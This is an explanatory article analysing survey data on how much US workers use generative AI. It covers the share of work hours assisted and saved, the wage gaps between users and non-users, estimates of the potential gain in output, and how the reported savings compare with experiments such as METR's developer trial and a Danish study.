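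In the August 2024 data, using the original weights, Bick and colleagues found that 15.4% of people who used generative AI outside work spent an hour or more on it on the days they used it, compared with 25.1% of those who used it at work. Among daily users, the shares were nearly equal, at 42.6% outside work and 41.8% at work. Use outside work was lighter overall because fewer people did it every day and occasional users used it only briefly.

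The August and November waves can't show a trend in time per day, because Bick, Blandin and Deming changed the answer options between them. The longest option in August was "more than an hour", which they split in November into one to four hours and more than four. Survey respondents often take the options as a hint about what is normal, so an hour a day may have looked extreme in August and moderate in November. On the revised weights, the share of work users reporting an hour or more rose from 25.1% to 36.9%, and among daily users from 43.3% to 65.7%. Adoption at work did not rise between the two waves, which also makes such a sudden jump in time per day less believable.

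### From minutes to a share of all work hours

Days and minutes of use together give the share of work hours assisted, which is the share of all hours worked that workers spent actively using generative AI. Because respondents answered in ranges, Bick and colleagues calculate a lowest and a highest value for each person.

Suppose a person worked 40 hours over five days and used generative AI on several of those days but not all, for between 15 and 60 minutes on each day they used it. They spent between 1.25% and 10% of their work hours using it. The low figure assumes two days of 15 minutes, or half an hour in total, and the high figure assumes four days of an hour each.

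In the February 2025 version of the paper, this calculation put the share of work hours spent using generative AI at between 6.0% and 24.9% for people who had used it for work in the week of the November 2024 survey. That is about half an hour to two hours a day in a 40-hour week. The St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025), the economists' own summary, calls the technology "an integral part of their work routines", which fits the top of that range better than the bottom.

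These users were 21.7% of workers on the original weights, and they used generative AI for 6.0% to 24.9% of their work hours. Multiplying the share of workers by each end of that range, with everyone else counted as zero, gives 1.3% to 5.4% of work hours for all workers. About a quarter of American workers used generative AI for their job, but it assisted only a few percent of all work hours because most users worked most of the week without it.

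The September 2024 version of the paper gave a range of 0.5% to 3.5%, based on the August wave. The increase to 1.3% to 5.4% is not evidence of growth, because it also reflects the new answer options. In August, for example, "some but not all" workdays could mean just one, so the lower bound had to be based on one day. The range in the *Management Science* version is 1% to 7%, mainly because the revised weights raise the estimated share of users.

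### Time savings

In November 2024 the economists also began asking users how much time generative AI saves them. They remind users how many hours they worked last week, then ask how many more they would have needed to do the same amount of work without generative AI.

In the first results, on the original weights, 33.2% of those who had used it that week answered an hour or less, 26.4% two hours, 20.0% three hours and 20.4% four hours or more. Dividing each person's saving by the hours they worked, Bick and colleagues got an average of 5.4% among users, or 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week. Including non-users, the average was 1.4% of all work hours. (Multiplying 5.4% by the 21.7% who had used it that week would give only 1.2%. On the revised weights weekly use was 26.4%, and the figures fit.)

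Time savings vary widely by occupation. People in computer and mathematical occupations used generative AI for nearly 12% of their work hours and reported saving 2.5% of their work time, while people in personal service occupations used it for 1.3% of their hours and reported saving 0.4%. Across occupations, a 10-percentage-point higher share of work hours spent using generative AI was associated with 1.7 percentage points more time saved.

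Some of the answers look optimistic. Among people who had used generative AI on only one day of the week, 55.6% said it had saved them two hours or more, but 78.9% had spent less than an hour on it. So at least a third of one-day users reported saving two hours or more with less than an hour of use. That can happen, for instance when a chatbot writes a script that would have taken all afternoon, but it seems unlikely for so many users.

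The question may understate the time heavy users save. Its top answer is "four hours or more", so a programmer who saved fifteen hours gives the same answer as one who saved four. This could be one reason workers in occupations with heavy use of generative AI report less time saved per hour of use.

### More users, but about the same use per user

Both measures have risen since 2024. Bick, Blandin and Deming report in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* that the share of all work hours saved rose from 1.41% in the last quarter of 2024 to 2.00% a year later, then to 2.16% in the first quarter of 2026 and 2.17% in the second. In a 40-hour week, 2.17% is about 52 minutes per worker, averaged over users and non-users.

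The FRED Blog reports that the share of work hours assisted by generative AI rose from 4.1% to 6.3% over roughly the same period. The 4.1% is near the middle of the 1% to 7% range, so these single figures are subject to the same uncertainty that the range shows.

Dividing both measures by the share of workers who used generative AI in the previous week shows what happened to the average user:

| | November 2024 | May 2026 |
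|---|---|---|
| Workers who used it for work last week | 26.4% | 39.2% |
| Work hours assisted, all workers | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Work hours assisted, per weekly user | 15.5% | 16.1% |
| Work hours saved, all workers | 1.41% | 2.17% |
| Work hours saved, per weekly user | 5.3% | 5.5% |

(The two rows per user assume that users work as many hours as other people. The 4.1% most likely belongs to November 2024, the first wave with the detailed answer options. If it belongs to August, use per user rose slightly more, from 14.5%.)

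The number of weekly users grew by almost half, while average hours per user barely changed, staying at a little over six in a 40-hour week. Nearly all of the growth in total hours therefore came from more people using generative AI. These averages give little support to the FRED Blog's conclusion that existing users are "leaning on it more heavily".

The averages don't rule out an increase in use among existing users either, because the 2026 average includes people who weren't users in 2024. Suppose 100 people each use generative AI for six hours a week. If they increase to seven hours and 50 new users join at four hours each, the average for all 150 is still six.

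Some evidence suggests that experienced users use generative AI more. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick and colleagues compared people who used it for at least one job task. Those who had already been using it six months earlier used it for about 0.4 more tasks than newer users with the same occupation and total number of job tasks. But early adopters may have been keener from the start, and using AI for more tasks doesn't necessarily mean spending more hours on it. Researchers would have to survey the same people repeatedly to find out whether people use it more as they gain experience.

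Active time may also be getting worse as a measure of how much AI does. An agent that works alone for an hour after a one-minute instruction adds only a minute to the hours assisted. The time-savings question should capture more of the agent's contribution.

If use per person stays flat, total hours can grow only as fast as the number of users. Even if every American worker used generative AI each week as much as current users do, it would assist about 16% of total work hours and save 5% to 6% of the total. People who don't yet use it are more likely to have jobs it can't help with much, so both shares would probably be lower.

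### Pay and frequency of use

People who often use generative AI are also paid more. Bick and colleagues compared users with non-users of the same sex, age group, race, education, occupation group and industry, using the two 2024 waves with the original weights. Workers who had used it every workday of the previous week earned 40% more per week than non-users, and those who had used it on some workdays earned 22% more. For people who used it for their job but hadn't done so that week, the difference from non-users was within the margin of error. Most of the gap came from hourly wages, which were 30% higher for daily users and 15% higher for those who used it on some days, and the rest came from longer hours.

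Workers who use AI more may be paid more for reasons other than AI itself. The occupation groups are broad, with "management" including both chief executives and restaurant managers, and the better-paid jobs within a group may involve more of the writing and analysis that generative AI is good at. More productive workers may also take up new tools sooner. Bick and colleagues mention both possibilities, along with an effect of AI on productivity, and say that they can't separate the three with their data.

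The size of the wage gap between generative AI users and similar non-users suggests that most of it isn't an effect of AI. If a daily user saved four hours in a 40-hour week, spent them on more work and was paid for the entire gain, their hourly wage would rise by 10%, a third of the gap for daily users. For AI to explain the rest, it would have to improve the quality of their work much more than its speed. The gap in 2024 was also about as large as the 1984 gap between people who used a computer at work and similar people who didn't.

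### From time saved to output

The pay gap matters for estimating how much more the economy produces, because an hour saved by a highly paid worker is usually worth more than one saved by someone on a low wage. In the online appendix, the economists use a standard model in which output depends on capital and labor:

gain in output ≈ labor share × (hours saved, weighted by wages ÷ hours worked, weighted by wages)

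Suppose two people each work 40 hours, one for $60 an hour and the other for $20. The first saves two hours with generative AI and the second doesn't use it. Together they save 2 of 80 hours, or 2.5%. Weighting the hours by wages raises the saving to $120 of $3,200, or 3.75%. In the November 2024 data, weighting raises the saving from 1.4% to 2.1%.

The calculation multiplies by the labor share because the extra hours of work would be done with the same buildings and equipment, so 1% more labor raises output by less than 1%. The economists use a share of 0.57, taken from Daron Acemoglu, and 2.1% × 0.57 gives a potential gain of 1.2%. (In the February 2025 version, the figures were 1.9% and 1.1%.) If the wage-weighted saving has grown at the same rate as the unweighted one, the same calculation would give about 1.8% for May 2026. These figures are total gains compared with an economy without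 generative AI, not annual growth rates.

Acemoglu's own estimate, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), was a gain of 0.7% spread over ten years. He based it on predictions of which tasks AI could help with, rather than on reported use.

The calculation assumes that workers spend all the time they save on more work for the same employer, but Bick and colleagues warn that they may not. If employers don't know that a report now takes two hours instead of three, the worker may take the third hour as a break, which benefits the worker but adds nothing to output. They considered this a real possibility because only 5.4% of firms had formally adopted generative AI in February 2024, so much of the use was probably informal. They therefore call the gain "potential" and say it may not show up in productivity statistics for now.

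The question about "the same amount of work" also doesn't measure whether the work was worth doing. Someone who uses a chatbot to expand a one-page memo to ten pages could truthfully report that the work would have taken four more hours without it, even if nobody needed the other nine pages. The question also measures no benefit if AI makes a report better but no quicker to write.

### How accurate are the reported savings?

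The economists check the reported savings against experiments. They divide the wage-weighted time saved by the wage-weighted hours of use to get the average saving per hour of use. In the February 2025 version, an hour with generative AI produced 33% more than an hour without it, and in the *Management Science* version, 30% more. Several randomized experiments that measured performance directly had found an average gain of 27%.

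That is encouraging, but the test is loose. It uses the midpoint of the bounds on hours. The same savings would imply a gain of about 20% per hour if the true hours were at the top of the February 2025 range, and about 85% if they were at the bottom, assuming that weighting by wages stretches both bounds equally. The economists also cite studies of individual tasks with gains ranging from 14% for customer support with an AI assistant to 56% for a single programming task, so almost any plausible answer from the survey would have been near one of them.

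A randomized trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives more direct evidence that people misjudge how much time AI saves them (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly allowed or barred AI for each task. The developers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI, but afterwards they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%.

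The slowdown is weak evidence about today's tools. The trial covered a few experts using early 2025 tools, and METR's follow-up, reported in February 2026, suggested a speedup. METR considered the new estimate unreliable, partly because developers withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The misjudgment is more relevant to the survey, because respondents there also have to imagine how long their work would have taken without AI. The survey also has no answer option for people whom AI slowed down, so they count as having saved an hour or less, which pushes the average up.

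For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in eleven occupations in Denmark and linked their answers to administrative records of their pay and hours. Users of AI chatbots reported saving about 3% of their work time, less than the 5.4% in the American survey. Humlum and Vestergaard found no detectable effect on earnings or recorded hours in any of the occupations. The data do not measure output, so the reported savings could still be real. Workers may have produced more without being paid more, or they may have kept the saved time for themselves while staying at work just as long.
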